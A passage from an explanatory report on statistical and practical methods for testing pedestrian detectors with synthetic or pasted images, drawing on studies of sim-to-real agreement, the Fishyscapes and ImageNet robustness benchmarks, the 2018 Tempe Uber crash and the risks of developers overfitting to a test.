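where SE_A and SE_B are their standard errors and r is the correlation between their results. If the standard errors are equal and r = 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. (Miller's worked example puts the reduction at a third, but the formula gives a half.) When several images show the same street, the team has to group the differences by street too.

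### Weighting by exposure

To estimate the miss rate in use, the team has to weight each result by its condition's exposure (the condition's share of real incidents) divided by the condition's share of the test. With headlights in 10% of real incidents and 50% of the test images, as before, an image with headlights has a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and one without has 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The 60 misses then count as 12, which gives the miss rate of 2% in use. *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) applies this method, called importance sampling, to tests of automated vehicles.

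The alternative is to simulate ordinary driving and wait for the rare event, which takes far longer. *Learned Control Variates for Rare Grid-Outage Estimation at Electric Vehicle Charging Stations* (2026) calculates that estimating an event of probability θ to within 10% of its value, at 95% confidence, takes about 400/θ simulation runs. If a child steps out in 1 of 5,000 frames and the detector misses 10% of those children, the probability θ of a miss in any given frame is 1 in 50,000, and the team would need about 20 million independent frames. Weighting avoids the need for so many frames, but only for conditions that the test includes, so it can't give a miss rate for rain if the test has no rainy examples.

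The estimate's accuracy depends on the exposure figures. Suppose the team estimated the share of incidents with headlights from the 4 real incidents, one of which had headlights. The 95% interval for the true share would run from 0.6% to 81%. Even if the detector missed exactly 20% of children under headlights, its miss rate in use could range from 0.1% to 16%.

The team can count oncoming headlights in ordinary recordings of streets at dusk, with no child present. If 40 of 400 separate drives showed oncoming headlights at a randomly chosen moment, the share would be 7% to 13%. The miss rate under headlights would then be the larger uncertainty, at between about 9% and 36% based on the 30 streets. The team also has to assume that children step out equally often with and without headlights, which may be false because a child who sees headlights may wait.

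The number of failures per year or per mile also depends on how often children step out. Four incidents in 20,000 frames are compatible with a long-run average of about 1 to 10 per 20,000 frames, so even a team that knew the miss rate exactly would know the frequency of failures only to within a factor of about nine. The team should therefore report the miss rate and the exposure (how often children step out) separately, each with its own interval, so that others can update the exposure when better traffic data arrive.

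### Correcting many derived cases with a few real ones

Weighting corrects the mix of conditions, but not for derived images being easier or harder than real ones. If the team has both real and derived versions of some cases, it can measure how the model's results differ between them and use that difference to adjust the results on the other derived images.

There are too few real incidents with children for this, so suppose the team tries it on adults, whom it can safely film at the kerb. It films adults in 100 streets and makes a derived copy of each scene by pasting an adult into the same place. It also makes 1,000 derived images from 1,000 other streets chosen in the same way.

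| 100 pairs (invented) | Missed in the derived copy | Found in the derived copy |
|---|---|---|
| Missed in the real image | 6 | 4 |
| Found in the real image | 2 | 88 |

The detector misses 10% of adults in the 100 real images, 8% in their derived copies and 7% in the 1,000 extra derived images. The real miss rate is 2 points higher than the derived one in the pairs, so the team adds 2 points to the 7% and gets 9%. This is prediction-powered inference. In general,

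estimate = R + β(D₂ − D₁)

Here R is the miss rate in the real images, D₁ the rate in their derived copies, and D₂ the rate in the extra derived images. The number β sets the weight given to the derived results. With β = 0 the team uses only the real images, and with β = 1 it gets the 9% estimate. The estimate moves down from 10% because the derived copies of the 100 streets had a slightly higher miss rate than the extra images, which suggests that these streets were a little harder than average.

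In the method of control variates, the team chooses β to make the uncertainty as small as possible. In this example the best value is 0.64, and the estimate is 9.4%. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, show that the variance is then

V × (1 − r² k/(k + n))

where V is the variance with real cases alone, n is the number of pairs, k is the number of extra derived cases, and r is the correlation between real and derived results in the pairs. With n = 100, k = 1,000 and r = 0.64, the variance falls by 37%. The 100 real images are then worth about 159. Even with an unlimited number of derived images, they would be worth only about 169, so the benefit depends mainly on how well each derived result predicts the real one.

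Luo and colleagues at NVIDIA tested the method on real drives and reconstructions of them in a simulator. For a car's closest distance to other vehicles at intersections, the correlation between real and simulated results was above 0.99. With 138 paired cases and 781 simulated ones, they got an interval as narrow as 807 real cases would have given. For a four-legged robot, the correlation was only 0.07, and the variance fell by less than 1%. They then trained a function to predict the real result from the simulated one, which raised the correlation to 0.62. But the training used 50 of their 200 pairs, and the variance fell by only about 6%. Real and simulated distances can match closely even when hits and misses do not, so a team testing a model on pedestrians may not get a correlation as high as the one at intersections.

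Tests of robot arms show more modest savings. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025), Badithela, Snyder and colleagues had an arm pick up toy kitchen items and other objects, and paired 60 real trials with simulated ones. When real and simulated results had correlations of 0.72 and 0.59, adding simulated trials saved more than 25% and 20% of the real trials, respectively. At a correlation of about −0.05, it saved none. They also warn that control-variate intervals can be too narrow in small samples, because testers must estimate the variance from the same few pairs. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies prediction-powered inference to delicate robot tasks, using a random selection of cases to repeat on the real robot. If testers chose only easy cases, the correction would be wrong for the rest.

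In *X4Val*, Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026) do without exact pairs. They train a network to predict real results from whatever related data exist, such as simulations or tests of earlier versions, then correct its predictions with real results not used in training. Using American test data to help evaluate a driving model in Germany reduced the variance by 15% to 20%. Using data from five earlier versions of a model reduced it by 38.4%, although that test used a simulation in place of real driving.

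All these methods need real cases sampled as they occur in use, and there are only 4 of a child at dusk. If 4 pairs disagreed as often as the adult pairs did, the correction alone would have a standard error of about 12 percentage points, more than twice the 5% limit. The team could apply the correction it measured on adults, but it would have to assume that pasting has the same effect for adults and children.

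## Whether results on derived examples match results on real ones

With only 4 real children at dusk, the team in the invented example can't measure how its results on derived images differ from results on real ones. It has to borrow that evidence from situations where testers had plenty of both. It also has to decide what kind of match it needs, because there are three different claims that people make about derived test data:

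- Ranking: a detector that does better than another on derived examples also does better on real cases.
- Rate: a detector misses the same share of derived examples as of real cases.
- Individual cases: a detector misses the derived version of a scene exactly when it would miss the real one.

Suppose three detectors miss 4%, 8% and 12% of real pedestrians, and 10%, 20% and 30% of derived ones. The order is the same, so the team could use the derived images to pick the best detector. But the derived rates are two and a half times too high, so the team would reject the first detector even though it meets the 5% limit on real pedestrians. If the derived rates were also 4%, 8% and 12%, the team could apply the limit correctly, but a developer who studied the derived misses to find their cause might still be looking at the wrong scenes. Agreement on every case would guarantee matching rates and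 rankings, but matching rankings don't guarantee matching rates or agreement on each case.

The airport's threat image projection scores, described earlier, supported the ranking claim but not the rate claim.

### Ranking models in generated weather

Loiseau, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, tested the ranking claim on 40 segmentation models trained only on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes in European cities. Segmentation models label every pixel of an image as road, person, car and so on. The researchers wanted to know how the models would rank in fog, rain, snow and darkness, and on Indian roads.

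To make the test images, the researchers trained an image generator to turn Cityscapes label maps, which mark the object each pixel belongs to, back into photographs. They then gave it label maps from the Cityscapes validation set with a text such as "in snow", and used each label map as the correct answer for the new image. They used no real pictures of the new conditions at this stage. For comparison, they ran the same models on real images from two public datasets, one of bad weather and night scenes and one of Indian roads.

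The score is again the overlap between marked and true areas, averaged over all object classes. Loiseau and colleagues report the Pearson correlation between the 40 scores on generated images and the 40 on real ones. The correlation is 0 if there is no linear relation and 1 if the paired scores lie exactly on any rising straight line, so it can be 1 even if every generated score is 20 points too low.

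| Correlation with scores on real images | Night | Rain | Snow | Fog | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated with Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Generated with SDXL, a larger model | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Fog computed from the physics of light | | | | 0.82 | |

These correlations are high, but the team needs to compare them with those from the ordinary test images it already has. In fog, scores on the unaltered Cityscapes images had a correlation of 0.78 with the real scores, so the images from the smaller generator added nothing. Images with a cruder, computed fog did worse than the unaltered ones, at 0.70. At night, the generated images were clearly useful, with a correlation more than twice that of the unaltered ones. Generated examples seem to help most where conditions differ most from the base dataset.

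A correlation is easier to judge as a success rate. If the scores are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.85 means that for two of the models picked at random, the one that scores better on generated data also scores better on real data about 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The success rate is probably lower for a team choosing between detectors of similar quality. The 40 models range from a small network for mobile phones to large recent ones, and models that differ greatly in quality are easy to rank. If the candidates' generated scores were spread half as widely, with the same scatter around the line, a correlation of 0.85 would fall to 0.63 and the success rate to 72%. Many of the 40 models are also closely related, including three versions of the same network, so they provide less evidence than 40 independent models would.

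The correlation also varies between classes, which the averages don't show. In India, it was 0.86 for people but slightly negative for bicycles. For people, it fell to 0.72 at night and only 0.52 in rain. A good average may come from roads and buildings, so the figure for people is more useful to a team worried about pedestrians.

Loiseau and colleagues also generated scenes that have hardly any real counterpart, such as a flooded street and a building on fire. Stronger models did visibly better on them than weaker ones, but the team had no real dataset to check this ranking against. They suggest using such images early on to filter out fragile prototypes before testing on real data. This is a sensible use for a rare scenario because a mistake at that stage loses the team a candidate but puts nobody at risk.

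### Pasted obstacles and real obstacles

A second experiment by the same researchers is closer to the invented detector's task of finding something in the road that should not be there. They used a generative model to insert 42 kinds of object that Cityscapes does not label, such as armchairs and zebras, into Cityscapes streets. They measured how well each of the 40 models signalled that it did not recognise the objects. For 656 images that people had picked for realism, the correlation between these results and results on real photographs of strange objects was around 0.8 on most measures. It was somewhat weaker for all 23,040 generated images. As a control, they also inserted cars, which the models can recognise, and the models responded to them much as they did to real cars.

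Blum, Sarlin and colleagues (2019), in *The Fishyscapes Benchmark*, got a less encouraging result with older methods. They tested 11 ways of detecting unknown objects on both pasted and real obstacles. The main pasted set has 1,000 Cityscapes images with objects such as cows, sofas and aeroplanes pasted in from another dataset. The real set has 275 photographs of obstacles that people had placed on roads, taken with the same camera setup as Cityscapes. They also made a new pasted set every three months with objects found on the web. The table gives the average precision of four methods, where 100 is perfect and random guessing scores below 3.

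| Average precision | Pasted, main set | Pasted, March 2019 | Pasted, June 2019 | Real obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned density of image features | 62.1 | 78.9 | 41.9 | 4.3 |
| Bayesian network | 48.7 | 52.1 | 54.7 | 9.8 |
| Extra class for unknown objects | 45.0 | 52.9 | 56.8 | 10.3 |
| Dirichlet network | 31.3 | 27.7 | 43.6 | 34.3 |

A team that chose a method by its results on the main pasted set would have picked the one in the first row, which ranked first of 11 methods there but fifth on real obstacles, with a score of 4.3. The Dirichlet network, which ranked seventh on the pasted set, had the best score on real obstacles, 34.3.

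Across all 11 methods, the rank correlation between the published scores on the main pasted set and those on the real one is 0.65. The Pearson correlation, which Loiseau and colleagues use, is only about 0.1, mostly because of the Dirichlet network. With so few methods, a single one can change the correlation a lot, so a team should also look at the scores themselves.

Part of the disagreement comes from how the objects were pasted in. Between March and June 2019, Blum and colleagues blended the objects in better by adding motion blur, depth blur and glow. The learned-density method fell from 78.9 to 41.9 and lost first place, while the Dirichlet network improved. The rank correlation with results on the real obstacles rose from 0.51 to 0.69. The June set also had different objects, but Blum and colleagues attribute the learned-density method's drop to the better blending, so the method had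 apparently been reacting in part to traces of editing.

The rest may come from differences in content between the two sets rather than from pasting. Blum and colleagues placed the pasted objects almost anywhere in the picture, while the real ones are mostly small and lie on roads in housing areas, industrial areas and car parks. According to *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021), the benchmark from which Loiseau and colleagues took their real photographs, obstacles fill 0.23% of the pixels in the real Fishyscapes set and 13.8% in those photographs. Loiseau and colleagues chose the photographs because the objects were similar in size to their inserted ones. This makes the test of the editing fairer, but it means their correlation of 0.8 applies to large objects, whereas the child in the invented example is only 26 to 53 pixels tall.

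Neither study directly covers children in the road. Blum and colleagues removed the recordings in which the obstacle was a child, because people are a normal part of Cityscapes and so don't count as unknown objects.

### Whether a ranking reflects more than general quality

A good model tends to do well on any test, so models can rank in a similar order on two test sets even if one doesn't include the hazard. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tried to remove this effect. They evaluated 204 image classifiers, most of them trained on the photograph collection ImageNet, under 213 test conditions.

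They first worked out how accurate a model should be on a new dataset, given its accuracy on the ordinary test set. A model's effective robustness is what it achieves beyond that:

ρ = a₂ − β(a₁)

Here a₁ is the model's accuracy on the ordinary test set, a₂ is its accuracy on the new one, and β is the trend that models without special training follow. If a model scores 80% on the ordinary test set, the trend predicts 70% on the new one, and the model gets 73%, its effective robustness is 3 percentage points.

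Taori and colleagues then compared effective robustness on computed changes, such as noise, blur, fog and snow, with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a set of real photographs collected in the same way as ImageNet. The correlation was 0.24. For adversarial changes, which an algorithm designs to fool the model, it was −0.05. They concluded that robustness to computed changes is at most weakly related to robustness to natural ones.

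This finding is consistent with the correlations of 0.7 to 0.9 for generated weather, because those compare raw scores, which include each model's general quality. It also doesn't rule out that computed fog predicts real fog. ImageNetV2 contains ordinary photographs, and ordinary accuracy predicts accuracy on it almost perfectly, which leaves little for any other test to predict. Taori and colleagues note that a specific computed change might still predict behaviour on a specific natural one.

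A safety requirement depends on the raw score, since a child is no safer if the detector is poor for ordinary reasons. But a team that spends weeks on derived examples should know whether scores on them predict scores on real examples better than scores on the base dataset do. Scores on Loiseau and colleagues' night images do, but scores on their fog images from the smaller generator do not.

The selection bias described earlier can distort a ranking, as it did with ImageNet-A, a test set containing only real photographs that one classifier, ResNet-50, got wrong. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it. Above that level, each extra point of ordinary accuracy came with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A. The selection made the weaker models look almost equal and exaggerated the differences between the stronger ones.

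### Estimating the rate for a small group

To check a detector against a 5% limit, the team needs to know the rate that the limit applies to. Van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues tested a method for estimating it, 3S Testing, on five datasets of medical and financial records in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023). The datasets are tables of numbers and categories, so the results may not apply to images.

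The method trains a generative model on the real test set, uses it to generate many more records of a small group, and runs the model being tested on those records. Van Breugel and colleagues compared the resulting accuracy with that on a much larger set of held-back real records. For an income dataset, they used about 2,100 test records and held back 19,600.

A generator trained only on the same test records can still help because it learns from all the groups together. If education affects income in much the same way in every group, the generator can apply this pattern to a group with few members, which makes the estimate for that group less noisy. However, this introduces an error wherever the group differs from the rest in a way that the generator has not learned.

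For groups defined by two features, such as young women, the estimates from generated records were off by 11.9 percentage points on average, compared with 20.3 for the real test records alone. An error of 11.9 points is still far too large for a 5% limit. The comparison covers only groups with at least 100 real test records. With 100 independent records, chance alone would produce an average error of at most 4 points, so something else must have contributed to both figures.

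The result depends heavily on the generator. van Breugel and colleagues normally use CTGAN, which was built for tables. They compared it with two alternatives on the five racial groups in the income data:

| Group's share of the data | Average error with CTGAN | With a normalizing flow | With TVAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 0.3 points | 16.3 points | 25.9 points |
| 9% | 17.6 points | 26.4 points | 35.4 points |
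| 3% | 3.0 points | 20.5 points | 24.1 points |
| 1% | 1.1 points | 27.1 points | 33.0 points |
| 1% | 1.0 points | 26.0 points | 37.7 points |

All three generators had the same training settings, so the alternatives might do better if each were tuned separately. CTGAN did very well on the two smallest groups. On the second-largest, its estimate was off by 17.6 points, although the test set should contain about 190 real records of that group. Counting the model's errors on 190 independent records would usually come within 3 points of the truth. A team evidently can't judge from a group's size whether the generator has learned it well.

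A general measure of quality, such as the distance between the generated and real distributions, can help a team choose a generator. The generator whose records came closest to the real distribution also gave the smallest errors. But van Breugel and colleagues found that even slight differences in this distance went with large differences in estimated accuracy, so a small distance does not guarantee a small error.

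To get an interval for the model's accuracy, they trained several generators independently and averaged the resulting estimates, plus or minus two standard deviations. With five or ten generators, these intervals were narrower than intervals from resampling the real test records and contained the true accuracy more often. However, generators trained on the same records can produce the same error. In the group where CTGAN's estimate was wrong by 17.6 points, the error varied by only about 0.3 points between repetitions, which suggests that several generators would have given similar wrong estimates.

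They also estimated how models tested on American prostate cancer patients would perform on British ones, using only a few known characteristics of the British patients. The average error was 2.3 points, compared with 25.8 for the American test data, and the method ranked the models correctly. The estimates were poor when only one characteristic was known. An error of 2.3 points would still be large when the limit is 5%.

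For groups with fewer than 10 real test records, the intervals were 10 to 20 points wide, and van Breugel and colleagues advise gathering more data. The 4 real frames of children at dusk fall below that threshold. If a generator were trained on the 20,000 dashcam frames, most of its examples of children would be in daylight, and most of its examples of dusk would show empty streets. The team would need to find out whether the generator could combine the two correctly, and 4 real frames are too few to determine that.

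Agreement can also vary for medical images. In the chest X-ray tests by Pérez-García and colleagues, the less biased models' scores on real and edited images differed by less than 2 points in one experiment and by 12 in the other.

### Missing the same objects

In *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration*, Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao (2024) distinguish four ways in which an individual synthetic image can match a real image of the same scene: in its pixels, in the detector's internal features, in the detector's output, or in the part of that output that matters for safety. They call the last one safety-aware fidelity. A badly drawn pedestrian 200 metres away doesn't lower an image's safety-aware fidelity if the car is moving slowly, because whether the detector finds that person doesn't affect safety.

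A synthetic image that looks almost the same as a real one won't necessarily give almost the same output, because detectors can react to changes that people can't see. Similar internal features don't guarantee the same output either, so the comparison of activations that Schnitzer and colleagues propose has the same limitation.

The formal definition is weak in that it counts a synthetic image as faithful if at least one real image of the same scene gives the same safety-relevant output. Suppose the detector finds a child in 99 of 100 real photographs of a scene and misses the child in one. A synthetic image of that scene would then count as faithful whether the detector found the child or missed it. In their experiments, Cheng and colleagues used a stricter test, comparing each synthetic image only with the real image it came from.

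In one study, researchers selected 90 images from KITTI, a dataset of real driving scenes, and made three synthetic versions of each. One version made the photograph look like the driving simulator CARLA. For the other two, a generative model redrew the scene, guided by either the outlines in the photograph or a map of distances. The researchers ran three detectors on all the images. They then compared each photograph with its synthetic versions and counted the safety-relevant objects that a detector found in only one image of each pair. They treated an object as relevant if it was large enough in the image, which they admit is an oversimplified substitute for a real safety analysis.

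| Objects found in only one image of a pair, 90 pairs | Simulator look | Redrawn from outlines | Redrawn from distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD300 | 105 to 130 | 107 to 117 | 240 to 256 |
| FCOS | 105 to 123 | 216 to 231 | 230 to 240 |
| Faster R-CNN | 215 to 244 | 475 to 512 | 592 to 610 |

Even the best combination had more than one such object per pair of images. These are counts, not shares of the relevant objects. The way the images are made matters a great deal, since redrawing the scene roughly doubled the disagreement for FCOS.

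The ranges in the table come from an attempt by Cheng and colleagues to reduce the disagreement by calibrating the synthetic images. They tried five values each of contrast, brightness and sharpness, and kept the combination with the fewest inconsistent objects. The best of the 125 combinations had 3% to 19% fewer inconsistent objects than the worst. The gain over unadjusted images can't be larger than that and is probably smaller.

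Cheng and colleagues chose the settings and measured the result on the same 90 pairs, so some of the gain may be luck. They say they still need to test the settings on new scenes. The best setting also differed between detectors, so a team would have to recalibrate whenever its developers changed the model. In a safety test, a team that adjusts its images until the results on them agree with past real results may also end up fitting the quirks of those few scenes.

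A simple total also mixes two errors with very different consequences. If the detector misses an object in the real image but finds it in the synthetic one, developers who rely on the synthetic test will overlook a danger. If it finds the object only in the real image, they just waste time. The two errors can cancel out, leaving the same miss rate on real and synthetic images.

In the previous section's 100 invented pairs of adults, the detector missed 6 adults in both images, 4 only in the real image and 2 only in the derived copy. The results agree in 94 pairs, but at these low miss rates about 84 would agree by chance even if the misses were unrelated. A more useful measure is the share of real misses that the derived copies reproduced, which is 6 of 10. With so few misses, the 95% interval for that share runs from about 26% to 88%, so even 100 actual pairs would give only a rough estimate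 of how often derived images reproduce individual failures.

The team also needs to know how often the detector gives different results on two real images of the same scene. Taori and colleagues used sets of neighbouring video frames that look alike to people but that classifiers label differently. If a detector misses an adult in one real frame and finds the same adult a tenth of a second later, its result on a derived copy cannot match both. The team could therefore film each adult for a second, measure how often results differ between pairs of real frames, and use that rate as the standard for the derived copies.

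Results can be compared object by object only if the real and derived images have the same layout. Cheng and colleagues also had the generative model DALL-E 3 draw scenes from written descriptions of the KITTI images. They could not control how many vehicles it drew or where, so they could only compare miss rates for nearby objects. Pasting and re-rendering keep objects in the same positions, which allows the stricter object-by-object comparison.

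Agreement also varied widely in the newer tests of cars and robots by Luo and colleagues (2025) and Badithela and colleagues (2025), where the case-by-case correlation between real and simulated results ranged from about zero to above 0.99. Good agreement on one task is therefore weak evidence that a simulator will match real results on another.

### Applying the evidence to a scenario with almost no real cases

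All of these researchers measured agreement where they had real data. The team has to assume that the agreement also holds for a child at dusk. Loiseau and colleagues ran one small test of this kind of assumption. They used generated images of many places and kinds of weather to correct the models' confidence scores, so that a model that is 80% confident is right about 80% of the time. When they left out the images of rain, the correction still improved every model's confidence scores on real images of rain. However, the remaining generated images included hurricanes and tornadoes, so rain was hardly a new condition.

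Newer generators and training methods also limit how far the older results apply. In Loiseau and colleagues' tests, the larger generator improved the correlation a lot for fog and India but not for night or snow, so a newer generator isn't necessarily better for a given hazard. Their 40 models were trained only on real images, but Hofmeijer and colleagues report that developers increasingly add synthetic images to scarce training data. A detector trained that way may handle generated test images differently from one trained only on real images, so the team would need to measure the agreement again.

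The team can use its own data to test whether its correction for adults also holds for children. It can film both on the closed road and paste copies of them back into the pictures. If pasting raises the miss rate by about 2 points for both adults and children, the team has a reason to use the correction for children. If it raises the rate by 2 points for adults and 10 for children, the adult correction doesn't work for children. The team should run this comparison with and without headlights, because headlights caused the earlier trouble with the cut-outs.

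The team can still use the 4 real incidents to detect a large mismatch in one direction. Suppose the detector missed 60% of the derived children. If it missed real children at the same rate, it would find all 4 only 2.6% of the time, so finding all 4 would suggest that the derived images are too hard. The opposite error is much harder to detect. If the detector missed 2% of derived children but 20% of real ones, it would still find all 4 real children 41% of the time, and the team would have no sign that its test was too easy.

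## When training data, test data and pass mark come from the same requirements

A test can be too easy even if every derived image is realistic. Developers usually gather training data from a list of requirements, and testers use the same list to choose test cases and set the pass mark. If the list leaves something out, both the training data and the test will lack it, and testers will not see the gap in the score. Training and testing can also share the tool that makes the examples, the people who see the results, or a measure of success that doesn't match the requirement well.

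### A hazard missing from the requirements

Suppose nobody on the invented team thinks of children on scooters, so the developers collect no pictures of them and the testers make none. The detector could then find all 600 children in the derived images and still miss every child on a scooter. Another 6,000 images made to the same specification would not change this.

The stop-sign example from Paterson and colleagues has a similar gap, because its table of conditions leaves out snow. They require data for every workable combination in the table, and they build the verification set from images at the extremes of the same ranges, plus combinations that experts consider difficult. Neither the initial data nor the verification set has to contain snow unless an expert mentions it. The omission could matter, since the stop-sign model that Sahu and Carlan tested missed about a third of the signs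 in artificial snow. However, the table is only an illustration, and Paterson and colleagues ask a team to justify its list of conditions.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, about 116 metres from the nearest crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the design of the driving system had not considered jaywalking pedestrians.

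The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 107 metres ahead. Within the system's limits on braking, the car could have stopped in about 40 metres. But the software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she was moving into the car's path. It registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact.

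The software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict from their movement that they would cross, but only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians, which it never did in this case.

Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers, so jaywalking was not a rare event that the company had failed to record. The company also used motorised dummies to train its operators for such encounters. More driving alone would not have fixed the problem, because recordings of jaywalkers don't help much if nobody has specified what the car should do about them.

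Accident records would not have helped much either. The ten-year crash history of that stretch of road listed no pedestrian deaths or injuries. In their 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, Uber's cars had not hit a pedestrian. A visit to the site might have been more useful. The median had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath, next to signs directing people to use the crosswalk. The city later counted 66 pedestrians there in one day, although a nearby concert probably raised the number.

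The NTSB's finding is about the software's design, so it doesn't prove that Uber's test data had the same gap. It does show that a design omission can remain after a great deal of driving. Other failures contributed to the crash. The operator's phone was streaming a television show, and she was looking down for most of the last six seconds. The NTSB concluded that she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or soften the impact if she had been paying attention.

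### The same generator for training and testing

If developers and testers make their examples with the same tool, the model can learn the tool's version of the hazard. Suppose the developers of the pedestrian detector paste children into street scenes using the same software as the testers. Even if the two groups use different children and streets, the detector may learn to find children by the editing traces the software leaves.

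Researchers who train image classifiers to cope with noise, blur and bad weather try to prevent this by keeping the test corruptions out of the training images. They often test on ImageNet-C, a benchmark that applies 15 kinds of computed corruption to photographs. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) argue that keeping the corruptions out is not enough. In a small experiment, they trained models on images altered in different ways and tested them on motion blur, which was not one of the alterations. Training with geometric changes, such as shifting the image, helped a lot, but training with colour changes did not help. The training method lays several altered copies of an image over one another, and slightly shifted copies combined this way look much like motion blur.

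To measure this similarity, Mintun and colleagues run a network on images before and after an alteration and average the change in its last hidden layer. This gives a list of numbers, f, for each alteration. The distance between a training method and a test corruption is

d = min ‖f(a) − f̄(c)‖

where f̄(c) is the average for the corruption and the minimum is over 100,000 alterations, a, sampled from the training method. One close match is therefore enough to make the distance small. They compared 512 training methods and found that a smaller distance generally went with a lower error. The rank correlation between the two was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions. It was poor for changes in brightness.

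Mintun and colleagues then checked whether the improvements carried over to different corruptions. They created 30 new ones, chose the 10 least similar to those in ImageNet-C, and set their strength so that a model with ordinary training did about as well on them as on ImageNet-C. The table shows four of the seven special training methods they tested. The gain is the reduction in error compared with ordinary training.

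| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on new corruptions | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on new corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 points | 2.0 points |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 points | 1.9 points |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 points | 5.3 points |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 points | 1.1 points |

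All seven methods did worse on the new corruptions. AugMix, which mixes many kinds of alteration, kept more than half of its gain, while Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the image, kept an eighth. The two methods scored almost the same on ImageNet-C, so a team relying on that benchmark could not have told which handled unfamiliar corruptions better. Five models that were robust for reasons other than augmentation showed no consistent loss, which suggests that the new corruptions were not simply harder.

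The exact figures depend on which corruptions are in the set. AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have gained almost nothing without two of the ten new corruptions. All the corruptions were also computer-generated, so the experiment doesn't show how much any method helps in real fog or snow.

In another experiment, they trained models on a mixture of images with motion blur and images with impulse noise, which scatters stray bright and dark pixels. The error on noisy test images stayed low until almost none of the training images contained that noise. A small number of images from the testers' tool in the training data could therefore be enough to spoil a test. Testers should routinely ask whether the training data includes such images, because augmentation is still a dominant way of making image models robust, as *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) notes.

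### Language models and the HANS test

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a test of whether a language model can tell if one sentence follows from another. Many models seemed to use a shortcut, answering yes whenever the second sentence reused the words of the first. But "The lawyer thanked the nurse" doesn't imply "The nurse thanked the lawyer", even though the two sentences use the same words. HANS uses templates to generate sentence pairs that test whether a model relies on this shortcut. Models trained on an ordinary dataset did very poorly on the pairs where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

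McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 examples of the same 30 types to the training data, without reusing any of the test sentences. Most of the retrained models did very well on HANS. They might have learned the templates, so the researchers also left some types out of training and tested the models on those. The models also improved on some of the omitted types.

They also tried a dataset made by other researchers, with a different vocabulary and with comparisons such as "more cheerful than", which HANS lacks. After the extra training, BERT, the strongest model they tested, improved a great deal on short sentences but only modestly on long ones. So the model had learned something useful beyond HANS, but how much could not be judged from its HANS score alone.

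### SMIRK and its simulator

SMIRK is a research system that brakes automatically for pedestrians. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2023) followed AMLAS to build a complete safety case for its machine-learning component, published in *Ergo, SMIRK Is Safe*. They kept the development data, internal test data and verification data separate, but generated all three with scripts in the same commercial simulator. A detector that had learned how the simulator draws people could therefore do well on all three.

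This is not a mistake for SMIRK, because the system runs only in that simulator and the simulated pedestrians are the ones it has to detect. It would be a mistake if someone used the same evidence to argue that the detector was safe on a real road. Paterson and colleagues welcome the SMIRK safety case as an independent evaluation of AMLAS. The safety case is good evidence that a team can follow the method from start to finish, but it can't show how well a detector that passes in a simulator would perform outside it.

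### Developers who learn from the test

Even with good requirements and two separate tools, a test loses value as developers learn from its results. Hawkins and colleagues want all information about the verification data hidden from the development team, because developers can add any single test case to the training data and find a model that handles it. That model may still fail on other cases in the same class of failures.

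Suppose the testers tell the developers which 6 of the 30 streets caused misses under headlights. The developers film those streets, add the pictures to the training data and submit a new version, which finds every child. The testers can't tell from the same 30 streets whether it has learned to deal with headlights or learned what those 6 streets look like.

Repeated testing can produce a false pass even if nobody looks at individual images. Suppose a detector fails in 10% of streets and the pass rule allows no failures in 30. It will pass by luck with probability 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. If the developers submit 20 versions that each fail in 10% of streets, and those failures are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.96²⁰, or roughly 56%. The chance would be lower if the versions failed in some of the same streets, as they probably would, but choosing changes that had helped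 in earlier tests would raise it.

After the Tempe crash, Uber simulated the event with newer software. The company told the NTSB that the new version would have classified the woman correctly 88 metres away and braked in time to prevent the crash. The developers already knew exactly where she had walked and had changed the software in response. The result is useful evidence about that one case, but it gives little information about how the software would handle someone in a wheelchair, or a group of people crossing elsewhere.

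Volvo also simulated what the car's factory-fitted emergency braking would have done if it had been on, using 20 variations of the woman's speed and angle. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Varying her movement tested the general problem better than replaying one path, but all 20 variations were based on the same crash, and Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

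Testers can't easily hide all the test data from the developers, who need to know what to repair. Paterson and colleagues expect the team to analyse the conditions in which a model fails verification, then perhaps gather more data and improve the model. Testers can limit the harm by reporting the condition, such as oncoming headlights, but not the images. They should still use new streets for the next test.

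### A pass mark that misses the purpose

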